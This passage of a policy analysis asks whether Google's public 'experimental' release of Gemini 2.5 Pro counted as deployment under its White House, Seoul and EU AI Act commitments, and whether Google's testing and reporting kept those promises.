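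The signatories accused Google of releasing 2.5 Pro without the transparency it had promised in Seoul. They objected to the missing safety report, the "minimal" model card that followed, and Google's refusal to tell journalists whether government agencies had taken part in testing. They also wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental doesn't free Google from its obligations. Once anyone on the internet can use a frontier system, they argued, "it has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

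They made three demands:

1. Google should define deployment clearly, in line with the common understanding that a publicly accessible model is a deployed one.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety evaluation reports of all future models.
3. For each release, it should state which government agencies and independent third parties are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

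The signatories offer little argument for their definition beyond common usage. A stronger argument would start from the purpose of testing. If the aim is to prevent misuse, the tests should come before a malicious user can get access, and once a model is public, Google no longer chooses who can use it. This reasoning supports the letter's definition for public releases like 2.5 Pro, but it doesn't settle whether restricted previews count as deployment.

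Some of the accusations don't depend on the definition of deployment. Google's refusal in April to discuss government testing would be a failure of transparency even if 2.5 Pro had not yet been deployed. In its background document, PauseAI says that Google violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess models before deploying them, and "explicitly" violated the promise to explain how outsiders such as governments are involved. The letter doesn't make this distinction. It is also slightly unfair about the timing, since it dates the first model card to a month after the release, when Google took 22 days.

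Google partly met the third demand on the day the letter came out by naming its outside testers to TIME. It did not define deployment or give a timeline for future reports. Nolan reported only that Google stood by its testing and reporting and believed it had fulfilled its commitments.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was also concerned about other companies but had focused on Google because Google DeepMind is based in London. Google was not the worst case, since Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Miller concluded more broadly that voluntary commitments weren't working and that governments should regulate.

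### How Google's own framework sets the date

In its replies to the two outlets, Google did not directly answer the request for a definition. But 24 days after the letter, it published a new edition of its Frontier Safety Framework that changed when safety review is due. It defined the new term in the next edition. Google DeepMind lists four editions.

| Edition | When Google tests for dangerous capabilities | When it must have reviewed the safeguards of a model at a critical level | How it defines the trigger |
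|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 17, 2024 | At intervals based on computing power and fine-tuning | Before "deployment", at one of its higher levels of protection | No definition |
| 2.0, February 4, 2025 | Regularly, and after exceptional gains in ability | Before "general availability deployment" | Public, intended for production use, and without significant restrictions on users or uses |
| 3.0, September 22, 2025 | For the "first external deployment" and after material gains in ability | Before any external deployment | No definition |
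| 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Before the "first external deployment", with an exception for low-risk access | Before any external deployment | Release to entities outside Google |

In the first edition, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power and efficiency that go into training, and after every three months of fine-tuning. These intervals have no fixed relation to release dates. Google also promised not to deploy a model with critical capabilities without suitable safeguards, but didn't define deployment.

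When 2.5 Pro came out, the edition in force was Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), published seven weeks earlier. It required a safety case for any model that reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument, which others can assess, that the developer has reduced a model's severe risks to an acceptable level. An internal governance body had to approve the safety case before "general availability deployment". Google DeepMind (2025) repeated that condition when it announced the new edition.

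This wording is the best evidence that Google linked its duties to the finished product, and it can also count against Google. The step's heading, "Pre-deployment review", suggests that deployment begins with general availability. But Google added "general availability" to "deployment" and defined the combined term in a footnote. The addition would be unnecessary if all deployment were general availability. On that reading, the experimental release of 2.5 Pro was a deployment, but of a kind for which Google had not promised a review.

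Even under the footnote's definition, which covers public deployments "intended for production use", it is unclear whether 2.5 Pro counts. When Google DeepMind announced the experimental model, it wrote that it would introduce pricing within weeks, allowing people to use 2.5 Pro for "scaled production use", in a post that thezvi reproduces. The paid preview opened ten days later. Google's 2024 API terms had barred production use of previews, so the announcement and the earlier terms support different answers about whether Google intended 2.5 Pro for production use.

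The rule required nothing of Google for 2.5 Pro in March or June, because Google found that the model had not reached a critical level. But if it had, the rule would have allowed Google to open an experimental version to hundreds of millions of people before anyone had approved a safety case. Google could still have held the model back, since the framework allowed it to pause deployment when safeguards were inadequate.

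Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) removed that gap by replacing general availability with "external deployments" and requiring approval of the safety case before them. In announcing this version, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) also said that these reviews come before external launches. Google also tied its tests to releases for the first time, promising a risk assessment "for" a new frontier model's first external deployment.

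The word "for" left some doubt about whether the assessment had to come first. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) changed it to "prior to" and added a glossary that defines external deployments as releases to entities outside Google, including general-purpose releases to the public. The definition contains no exception for experimental or preview models. A release like the one in March 2025 would clearly count as an external deployment, and Google would have to assess the model's dangerous capabilities before releasing it.

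The exception is for small, private releases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. Google may skip the assessment for these if its internal governance function accepts the remaining risk. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the edition overall but criticizes the framework's continued reliance on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

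Google's definition is broader than the one the lawmakers requested because it includes private releases as well as public ones. But Google didn't present either edition as a response to the lawmakers. EU rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the 2025 edition uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so the EU rules may have influenced Google more than the lawmakers' letter did.

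The new wording doesn't settle when Google must publish. In both recent editions, Google says it aims to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, but it doesn't promise the public a report at first external deployment. Google has often published model cards on launch day since then, though the framework doesn't require this. The framework is also Google's own policy, so its definition doesn't determine what "deploying" meant in the earlier promises. The definition does make it harder for Google to argue today that an open preview isn't a deployment.

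### Four tests of deployment

The dispute suggests four tests for whether a company has deployed a model: whether the public has access, how many people are exposed, whether the model is in commercial use, and what the developer calls it. The table applies these tests to the spring of 2025.

| Test | Experimental release, March 25 | Rollout to free app users, days later | Paid preview, April 4 | General availability, June 17 |
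|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | Deployed | Deployed | Deployed | Deployed |
| Number of people exposed | Depends on the threshold | Deployed | Deployed | Deployed |
| Commercial use | Depends on what counts as commercial | Depends on what counts as commercial | Deployed | Deployed |
| Developer's label | Not deployed | Not deployed | Not deployed, if only general availability counts | Deployed |

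The lawmakers' test is whether the public can use a model, which outsiders can check without any information from Google. On March 25, anyone could use 2.5 Pro for free in AI Studio. The test doesn't depend on how prominently a company offers its model. One user quoted by Mowshowitz complained that the Gemini app showed non-subscribers no sign of the new release. That lack of publicity matters little for preventing misuse, because someone looking for a powerful model to misuse could still have found it in AI Studio.

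The access test ignores how many people a release reaches. A fault that affects one conversation in a million matters more when hundreds of millions of people use the model, and Google's recent frameworks list the scope of a deployment among the factors in judging risk. But any threshold for the number of users would be arbitrary, and only the developer knows that number while the release is under way. A threshold also works poorly for the gravest kinds of misuse, because a single capable attacker may be enough to cause the harm. Scale is therefore more useful for deciding how thorough the tests should be than for deciding whether Google has to test at all.

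Commercial use can mean that customers pay for the model, that they build products on it, or that the developer offers it as part of its business. In the last sense, 2.5 Pro was commercial from the first day, because subscribers were paying for the app that included it, and in most countries Google could use free users' prompts to improve its products. If customers must pay for the model itself, deployment began with the preview of April 4. But whether customers pay for a model has little to do with how dangerous it is. A free model can help an attacker as much as a paid one, and free access may attract more people who don't want to give payment details.

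Going by the developer's label gives the clearest dates and requires no judgment about how many people used a model or whether they paid, but it also produces the oddest result for 2.5 Pro. From April 4, Google offered the same model under two names, a free experimental version and a paid preview. If leaving the experimental stage counts as deployment, Google had deployed the model under one name but not the other. If only general availability counts, Google had not deployed it under either name, although hundreds of millions of people could use it.

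The first three tests date deployment between March 25 and April 4. By any of them, Google deployed 2.5 Pro before it published the first model card on April 16 and the dangerous-capability results on April 28. Both documents came out before deployment only if deployment began when the label changed to general availability on June 17.

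## Deployment and public release in the White House and Seoul promises

Google made its main safety promises to governments, at the White House in July 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Neither set of promises mentions general availability. At the White House, Google and six other companies promised tests and reports for public releases. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess their models before deploying them but didn't define deployment. Whether Google broke its promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro depends on the clause, because the start of deployment matters for only some of these duties.

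### Public releases in the White House commitments

The Biden administration published a fact sheet and a full list of eight commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the fact sheet. In the fact sheet, the companies promise "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the testing.

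The full list, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is less specific about when testing must happen. In it, the companies promise to develop a red-teaming regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The word "for" leaves open whether the tests have to come first, as it does in Google's own framework before 2026. The list's introduction mostly settles the question, because it describes a duty to make products safe before introducing them to the public and includes outside testing in that duty. A company could argue that it signed only the list, but the fact sheet makes that argument weak.

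At the time, at least one outside expert, Paul Barrett of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, took "release" to mean making a model available to the public. He told VentureBeat that he welcomed the promise to test before releasing, instead of waiting for problems to arise "in the wild", which he explained as meaning once models are available to the public. By that standard, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025.

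The list is also slight evidence that a preview can count as a release. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of "currently released models". In July 2023, Amazon was offering Titan only in a limited preview, and it didn't make Bedrock, the service customers use to access Titan, generally available until that September. Whoever drafted the list may not have been thinking about release stages, but it would be odd to count Titan as released in 2023 but not a model that Google opened to everyone in 2025.

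Google's better argument would be that an early version released to gather feedback is a minor release. The testing promise covers "major" public releases and the reporting promise "significant" ones, and the White House defined neither word. This argument might work for an obscure experimental model that a few thousand developers try, but not for one that Google called its most intelligent and gave to all its free users within days.

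### Reports, and which models need them

In the sixth commitment, the companies promise to publish reports on new significant public releases. A report should cover the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where it can responsibly disclose them. It should also cover the model's limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". That wording implies that the testing comes before the decision to deploy, but it doesn't establish when the company must publish the report.

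The list has no deadline for reports. The strongest argument for publishing on launch day again comes from the introduction, where the administration says that making a product safe before introducing it includes "making the results of those assessments public". But this is a statement of principle, and a company that publishes its report three weeks after a release has still published a report for that release.

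The White House commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post by Ee and O'Brien for the research organization GovAI, describes this focus on frontier models as one of the announcement's notable features. The word "current" is ambiguous because it could refer to July 2023 or to the day a company releases its new model.

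Gemini 2.5 Pro is easily in scope if the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, as is nearly every leading model since. If the frontier instead advances with each new model, 2.5 Pro was in scope only if it was more powerful than anything else on the market in March 2025. It probably was, since its score on Humanity's Last Exam was about twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though one benchmark isn't enough to establish that a model is more powerful overall.

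Because the industry frontier keeps moving, the choice of release date can decide whether the promise applies. If Google had dated the release of 2.5 Pro to general availability in June, it could have argued that the model no longer exceeded the frontier and needed no report. By then OpenAI had released o3, which beat the March version of 2.5 Pro on that exam. A developer could avoid the commitments for a model by keeping it in preview until a competitor overtook it, which is a good reason to count from the day the public gets access.

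Companies that joined in September 2023 accepted a different threshold. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), their promises apply to a model more powerful than the company's own best, regardless of what competitors have released. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have met this threshold too, but it didn't apply to Google, which had signed the July version.

Gemini 2.0 Pro, an experimental model for which Google never published a model card, is harder for the company to defend than 2.5 Pro. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, the model was in scope, and Google released it to the public without a report. That would be a clear breach, unless the release was not "significant" or the few scores that Google later published in the 2.5 Pro card count as a report. If the frontier moves as new models come out, 2.0 Pro may have been out of scope, because competitors already had models of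 similar ability.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such American or European regulation applied in March 2025. Google could argue that the 2023 promise had lapsed for models released after the EU's rules began to apply that August, because the White House didn't specify whose regulations would replace it.

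### Deploying in the Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are more formal, with eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only one update after publication, which added more organizations in February 2025, so the original wording still applied when Google released 2.5 Pro.

In paragraph I of AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies undertake to assess the risks of their models "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system". They also undertake to assess risks before and during training, but only "as appropriate", a qualifier that isn't attached to assessment before deployment. Under this wording, a signatory can decide that a model in training needs no assessment, but it has to assess any model before deploying it.

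Scope is less of a problem in the Seoul commitments than in the White House list. The signatories defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals them is covered. They also defined home governments and explained what thresholds can measure, but they did not define "deploying". Perhaps nobody in May 2024 expected a dispute about it, or 16 companies with different release practices would have struggled to agree on a definition.

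There are three plausible readings.

Under the **any outside access** reading, a company deploys a model as soon as anyone beyond its staff can use it. Taken strictly, this counts giving a model to outside evaluators as deployment, which conflicts with paragraph I, where the signatories wrote that risk assessments should consider external evaluations. With an exception for evaluators, this reading dates the deployment of 2.5 Pro to March 25, since Google's changelog lists no earlier access for customers.

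Under the **open public access** definition, a company deploys a model when members of the public can use it. This definition allows outside evaluators to test a model before it counts as deployed, and it also makes March 25 the deployment date.

**General availability.** A company deploys a model when it declares the model finished, which for 2.5 Pro was June 17. Google can support this reading with the phrase "general availability deployment" in the second edition of its Frontier Safety Framework. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish such frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Governments could therefore read Google's wording before it released 2.5 Pro. The signatories had also said that their approaches might change, provided they explained the changes publicly.

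Treating general availability as the start of deployment is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV. In that paragraph, the companies promise to deploy a model only if they judge that its remaining risks are below the thresholds they have set, and in the extreme not to deploy it at all. If an experimental release isn't deployment, a company could find a model's risks intolerable, open it to hundreds of millions of people as an experiment, and still keep the promise. No government would have wanted that, and it is hard to believe the companies thought they were offering it. Google's framework also linked general availability to the review of safeguards for models at a critical level, not to the assessment of every model.

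Open public access is therefore the best reading of "deploying" in the Seoul promise, and it makes that promise consistent with the White House one. But this reading is an inference from the document's purpose, and Google could reasonably say that the governments could have written that meaning into the text.

If Google's account is accurate, it kept the promise in paragraph I even if deployment began on March 25. The signatories promised an assessment, without specifying how thorough it must be, who must carry it out or which tests it must include. Google says it ran evaluations before the release. Even its inference from the tests of Gemini 2.0 is an assessment, though it is thin evidence about a much stronger model.

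### The charge of late reporting

Google published its first model card for 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release and its dangerous-capability results 34 days after. The sixth White House commitment is the most specific promise that this delay could have broken. It applies to public releases, so the experimental label doesn't excuse Google. But the delay isn't a clear breach, because the commitment sets no deadline. By April 28, Google had published most of what the White House list calls for. The verdict is "arguably broken" because it depends on how long a delay would have been reasonable.

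Users most needed the report during those weeks, which counts against Google. In Google's favor, the White House list could have included deadlines but didn't.

The Seoul commitments are weaker on this point than the lawmakers' letter suggests. Before the numbered paragraphs, the signatories affirm eight current best practices, which closely follow the headings of the eight White House commitments. One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Seoul version omits the White House details about public releases and the contents of reports. It doesn't specify what triggers a report or when it is due, so Google kept this commitment by publishing in April.

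Paragraph VII adds a promise of "public transparency" about how a company implements the other paragraphs, except where disclosure would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. Google didn't cite this exception in its replies to reporters. It could argue instead that its published framework already explained how it assesses models in general. Critics can answer that the framework doesn't show whether Google followed it for 2.5 Pro. Both are fair readings of a vague clause, so Google arguably broke this promise too, though the case is weaker than under the White House list.

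### The UK institute's access after release

Google has acknowledged that it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK AI Security Institute only after the public release. Doing so did not violate the Seoul commitments.

Under paragraph I, risk assessments "should" consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Independent third parties, home governments, and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate" are listed as examples of evaluators. A company that considers no external results can say that none were appropriate, and the document contains no standard for disputing that claim.

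The UK also isn't Google's home government, which the signatories defined as the government of the country where the organization has its headquarters. Google's headquarters are in California. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the signatory is Google. The UK institute could still take part as an independent evaluator or as a body that the US government considers appropriate, but neither role gives it a right to access a model before launch.

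The critics would have a stronger case if they cited Bletchley Park, where the UK held the first summit in the series in November 2023. After a session that included Google DeepMind, the British government, as chair, published a statement on safety testing. In that statement, governments and companies recognized that both have a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after deployment. A few months earlier, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK early or priority access to models for research and safety.

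The evidence shows only that Google arguably broke its promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If testing before deployment meant testing before the public could use a model, Google didn't meet that understanding. But the Bletchley statement is a chair's account of a discussion, and it doesn't require every model to go to every institute. Google had given the UK earlier generations of Gemini, and it could describe that as the collaboration it had agreed to.

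External red-teaming under the White House commitments doesn't have to involve a government. Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis would all qualify as independent experts. If any of them tested 2.5 Pro before March 25, Google can claim to have kept the promise in the fact sheet. If all three started later, Google broke that promise, at least for anyone who accepts the fact sheet's use of the word "before". Google could settle the question by publishing the date each of them started testing.

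The G7 governments took a similar approach to the White House in their Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023. In AGORA's copy of the fact sheet, the US government hopes that the company commitments will support the G7 process. Under the code, developers should test at several points, in particular before deployment and before placing a system on the market, and should combine internal with independent external testing. They should also publish transparency reports on "all new significant releases". That phrase doesn't include the word "public", so a limited preview could count. Like the White House, the G7 set no deadline. The code is guidance from governments to developers, so it is better evidence of what governments expected in 2023 than of what Google promised.

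### The refusal to say who had tested the model

In paragraph VIII the companies promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and civil society are involved in assessing the risks of their models. A company may therefore involve nobody, but it must then say so. The paragraph has no "as appropriate" and no exception for commercial secrets. It also doesn't depend on deployment, so labelling a model experimental makes no difference.

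Google left Fortune's questions about government testing unanswered in April 2025 and named its outside testers only in August.

PauseAI calls this an explicit violation, but "explicit" goes too far. The Seoul signatories didn't promise to name their testers, to answer journalists, or to give a separate account for each model. A company could try to satisfy the paragraph with a general description of its outside testing, and the April card contained a little of that. But Google published so little before August that it hardly explained "how" anyone was involved, and an outsider couldn't tell whether any government had seen the model. This promise was arguably broken until August, and the case for that is stronger than for any of the other promises.

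### Verdicts by clause

The table gives a verdict for each promise under the two possible dates. "Any outside access" (with an exception for evaluators) and "open public access" share a column because both set the date at March 25.

| Promise | Deployed or released on March 25 | Deployed or released on June 17 |
|---|---|---|
| White House 1: internal red-teaming | Kept, if Google's account is accurate | Kept |
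| White House 1: external red-teaming | Arguably broken | Kept |
| White House 6: public report | Arguably broken | Kept |
| Bletchley: government testing before deployment | Arguably broken | Kept, if the UK institute had the model by then |
| Seoul I: risk assessment before deploying | Kept, if Google's account is accurate | Kept |
| Seoul I: considering external evaluations | Kept | Kept |
| Seoul best practices: public report | Kept | Kept |
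| Seoul VII: public transparency | Arguably broken | Kept |
| Seoul VIII: explaining outsiders' involvement | Arguably broken | Arguably broken |

For the White House rows, only the March column fits the wording of the promise, because the model was clearly public by then. For Seoul, the June date is possible but unlikely.

If deployment began with general availability in June, Google had to assess the June version of the model. The capability results in its May card come from earlier versions, a problem that Google's defenders tend to overlook.

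None of the verdicts is "plainly broken". This is partly to Google's credit and partly because of how the governments and companies wrote the promises, since it is very hard to break a promise by being late if it sets no date.

The promises are also voluntary. VentureBeat noted in 2023 that the White House commitments were unenforceable, and Barrett wanted Congress to follow them with legislation on transparency. The wording still matters, even though no court will ever rule on "as appropriate", because a company can break a voluntary promise and governments held off from stricter rules partly because they had these ones. The voluntary character matters more for how to read the gaps. Companies accepted the texts because of phrases like "should" and "if at all", so it would be unfair to ignore those phrases when a company uses the discretion they gave it. It is just as fair to hold companies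 to "before deploying", where they reserved no discretion.

### What Google has promised since

On September 29, 2026, Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with five other companies. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers:

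1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. A committee of independent board members that oversees the rest.

The accord's controls cover training as well as deployment, so they apply regardless of when deployment starts. Google would have to monitor a model like the March 2025 version of 2.5 Pro whatever it called the release. The accord therefore avoids the Seoul commitments' problem of determining when deployment starts.

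The promised auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is different from testing a particular model before people can use it. In Mascellino's account, the auditors and internal teams report to the board committee, and there is no duty to publish anything. A company could satisfy all four layers and still open a preview without a model card.

The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. None of these deadlines is tied to a release, so Google could open a powerful new preview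 in mid-January without missing one, even if its standards weren't ready. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it to reporters as a start.

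A separate US process does depend on release. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order under which developers of "covered frontier models" may give the federal government access for 30 days before they release a model. EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) adds that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and that the order creates no licensing requirement. The government decides which models are covered through a process led by the director of the National Security Agency. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, signed voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release.

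The meaning of "release" still matters for Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google said it had entered in the government's voluntary process. Selected defenders got the model on October 28 and the public got it on November 10. The government would have needed the model by September 28 to have it for a full 30 days before the defenders, but only by October 11 to have it for 30 days before the public. A developer that counts from the public release can therefore have customers using a model while the government is still reviewing it.

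Google may eventually face a more demanding arrangement that it helped create. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing, but had not committed to, an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who proposed an organization modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American securities industry's self-regulator. Such a body would have to decide from the start whether a public preview counts as deployment, because its members would need to know when to submit their models for testing.

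Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration in Paris on November 9, 2026. Google was not on the initial list of signatories in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to meeting safety standards "across the model lifecycle", with independent third-party evaluation, and to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork. Google could still join, and would then be making a firmer promise to publish than it made in Seoul, though the declaration, like the Seoul commitments, sets no deadline for publishing the findings.

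## Placing on the market in EU law and the Code of Practice

The Seoul signatories promised to assess their models before "deploying" them but never defined the word. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a company instead takes on most of its duties for a general-purpose model when it places the model on the market. The Act uses "deployer" to mean whoever uses an AI system professionally, such as a hospital that runs a chatbot built on Gemini. Google is the "provider", and it places a model on the market on the day it first supplies that model in the EU.

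A public preview almost certainly meets that test, even if it is free. This matters in practice because the EU's Code of Practice, which Google signed in the summer of 2025, sets deadlines that companies count back from the day they place a model on the market.

### The first commercial supply

The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the two definitions that the test combines. "Placing on the market" means making a model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

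The word "first" is the main obstacle to dating placement from general availability. A provider places a model on the market only once, so general availability can be the date only if the provider had not supplied the model before then. Neither definition mentions stability, support or permission to use the model in production, which are the differences between Google's release stages.

Google might argue that a free experiment isn't a commercial activity. *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the European Commission's handbook on product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. Whether a supply qualifies depends on factors such as its regularity, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't qualify. Google releases models regularly,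 and when it announced Gemini 2.5 Pro, it planned to charge for it within weeks.

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) meets this definition. The Seoul signatories described the abilities of frontier AI in almost the same words, so Google's leading Gemini models belong in this class.

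### Which releases the Commission counts

The Commission explained how it reads the definitions in July 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give nine examples of placement. In most of them, a provider makes a model available in the Union for the first time by one of these routes:

- an API
- a cloud computing service
- a chatbot on the web
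- a mobile app in an app store
- a software library, a public download, a physical copy or a copy on a customer's own machines

The ninth example is a company's internal use of a model in processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the public in March 2025 through AI Studio, the API and the Gemini app, all of which match examples on the list. Google's API terms have special rules for European users, so the company clearly offers them the service. If the AI Act's duties had applied that month, the free experimental release would have triggered them.

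The list isn't conclusive. The Commission wants each case assessed individually, in line with the Act and the Blue Guide, and its guidelines don't bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will follow the guidelines when it enforces these rules, so a company that relies on a different reading risks enforcement action.

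The European Commission's guidelines don't mention preview, beta or experimental versions, and in May 2026 their web page still had only the July 2025 text. The Commission came closest to the subject in an answer to a question about new models, where it wrote that a release a provider brands as new isn't necessarily a new model under the Act, because that depends on how the provider trained it. If branding doesn't decide whether a model is new, it probably doesn't decide whether a model is on the market either.

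### The case that a preview is only a test

Google's best argument would start from Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing or development activity on a model before the provider places it on the market. Google could describe an experimental release, made to gather feedback, as a test of a model still in development, and argue that it placed the model on the market only when it released the stable version.

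This argument is weak because the exclusion ends once a model is placed on the market. Google would first have to show that opening the model to the public wasn't a supply for use, and calling the release a test doesn't show that, because a release can be both. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the exclusion ends much earlier and covers only what a company does before it deploys a model to its own staff. Pistillo works for Apollo Research, one of Google's outside testers. Pistillo's reading is contestable, but even a much more generous one would not cover a release to the public.

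Google could also point to the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping. But this exception also ends once a model is placed on the market, and *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, limits it to models used for the "sole purpose" of those activities. Google said it gave 2.5 Pro to all its free users to reach more people quickly, which isn't one of those activities.

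#### Feedback and staged access

Collecting feedback doesn't keep a model off the market either. The Code of Practice lists "collecting end-user feedback" as its first example of post-market monitoring, which it defines as monitoring a model from the day its provider places it on the market. It also suggests that providers could limit access to vetted users at first and then expand it "based on post-market monitoring". Its drafters evidently expected companies to release models gradually and learn from users after placing them on the market.

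#### Testing in real-world conditions

Legislators foresaw that companies would want to test AI on real people before selling it. Under point 57 of Article 3, "testing in real-world conditions" doesn't count as placing on the market if the company meets certain conditions. But the definition covers only AI systems, which combine a model with other components, as the Gemini app does. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself is a model, so the definition doesn't cover it.

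There are two ways to qualify. A company can test its system in a regulatory sandbox, following a plan agreed with a public authority that supervises the work. The second route, in *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, is for high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in employment or law enforcement. These tests may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. An ordinary public preview of a chatbot doesn't follow either route.

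The restriction to systems gives Google one decent textual argument. The last sentence of Article 2(8) removes real-world testing from the exclusion for research and testing. If real-world testing is defined to cover only systems, that sentence doesn't apply to models, and testing a model in the real world could still fall within the exclusion.

But the exclusion would still end once the model is placed on the market. The public usually gets the model as part of a system, and under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available has placed the model on the market too. That covers the Gemini app, and the Commission's list of examples covers the API. It would also be odd for legislators to set conditions for testing systems on the public if companies could avoid them by calling the release a test of the model inside.

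#### Pre-production units

The Blue Guide is more favorable to Google than the Act. Under the Guide, placing a product on the market "requires that the manufacturing stage has been completed". Its list of cases that don't count as placement includes transferring pre-production units for testing or validation while they are still at the manufacturing stage. Under this rule, a carmaker doesn't place a car on the market by sending a prototype to a laboratory for crash tests.

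A preview open to millions fits this exception badly. Most people who opened 2.5 Pro wanted help with code, homework or email, and weren't validating the model for Google. It is harder to say whether the model was still "in manufacture", since Google was working on its successors. But people were using the March version, which Google had finished training.

The next exception covers products that companies display or operate at trade fairs and demonstrations. It applies only under controlled conditions, which the Commission says means that experts operate the product and the public has limited contact with it. The exhibitor must also put up a visible sign saying that the product may not go on the market until it complies. A product at a trade fair therefore needs both the sign and the controlled conditions, whereas Google's experimental releases had only a label.

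The Commission's guidelines further weaken the manufacturing argument. They treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run (the long first phase in which a model acquires its general abilities) as a single model, including anything developed after the model is placed on the market. A provider can therefore place a model on the market and keep developing it. If placement had to wait until development ended, a company that improved its model every month would never count as having placed it on the market.

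The exception fits outside evaluators much better. When Google sends an unreleased model to a safety institute, the institute tests it rather than using it as a product. The Code requires outside evaluation before placement, which would be impossible if giving evaluators access were placement. An announcement alone probably doesn't count as placement either. Under the Blue Guide, offering a finished product can amount to making it available, but Google offered nobody access when it announced Gemini 4 Argon as "rolling out soon" in September 2026.

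### What the Code requires before placement

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025) turned those duties into specific steps in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. But the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, while other companies must show that their own methods are adequate.

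A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, regardless of when or how the model is released. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before pre-training begins, so the notice can be due months before the provider chooses a label for the release.

#### The framework and the risk assessment

A signatory needs a safety framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Google has had such a framework since 2024, so this deadline matters more to newcomers.

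The main duty is the full risk assessment, which a signatory must carry out "at least before placing the model on the market" (Measure 1.2). It has four steps:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks.
2. Analyze each one, including by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again.

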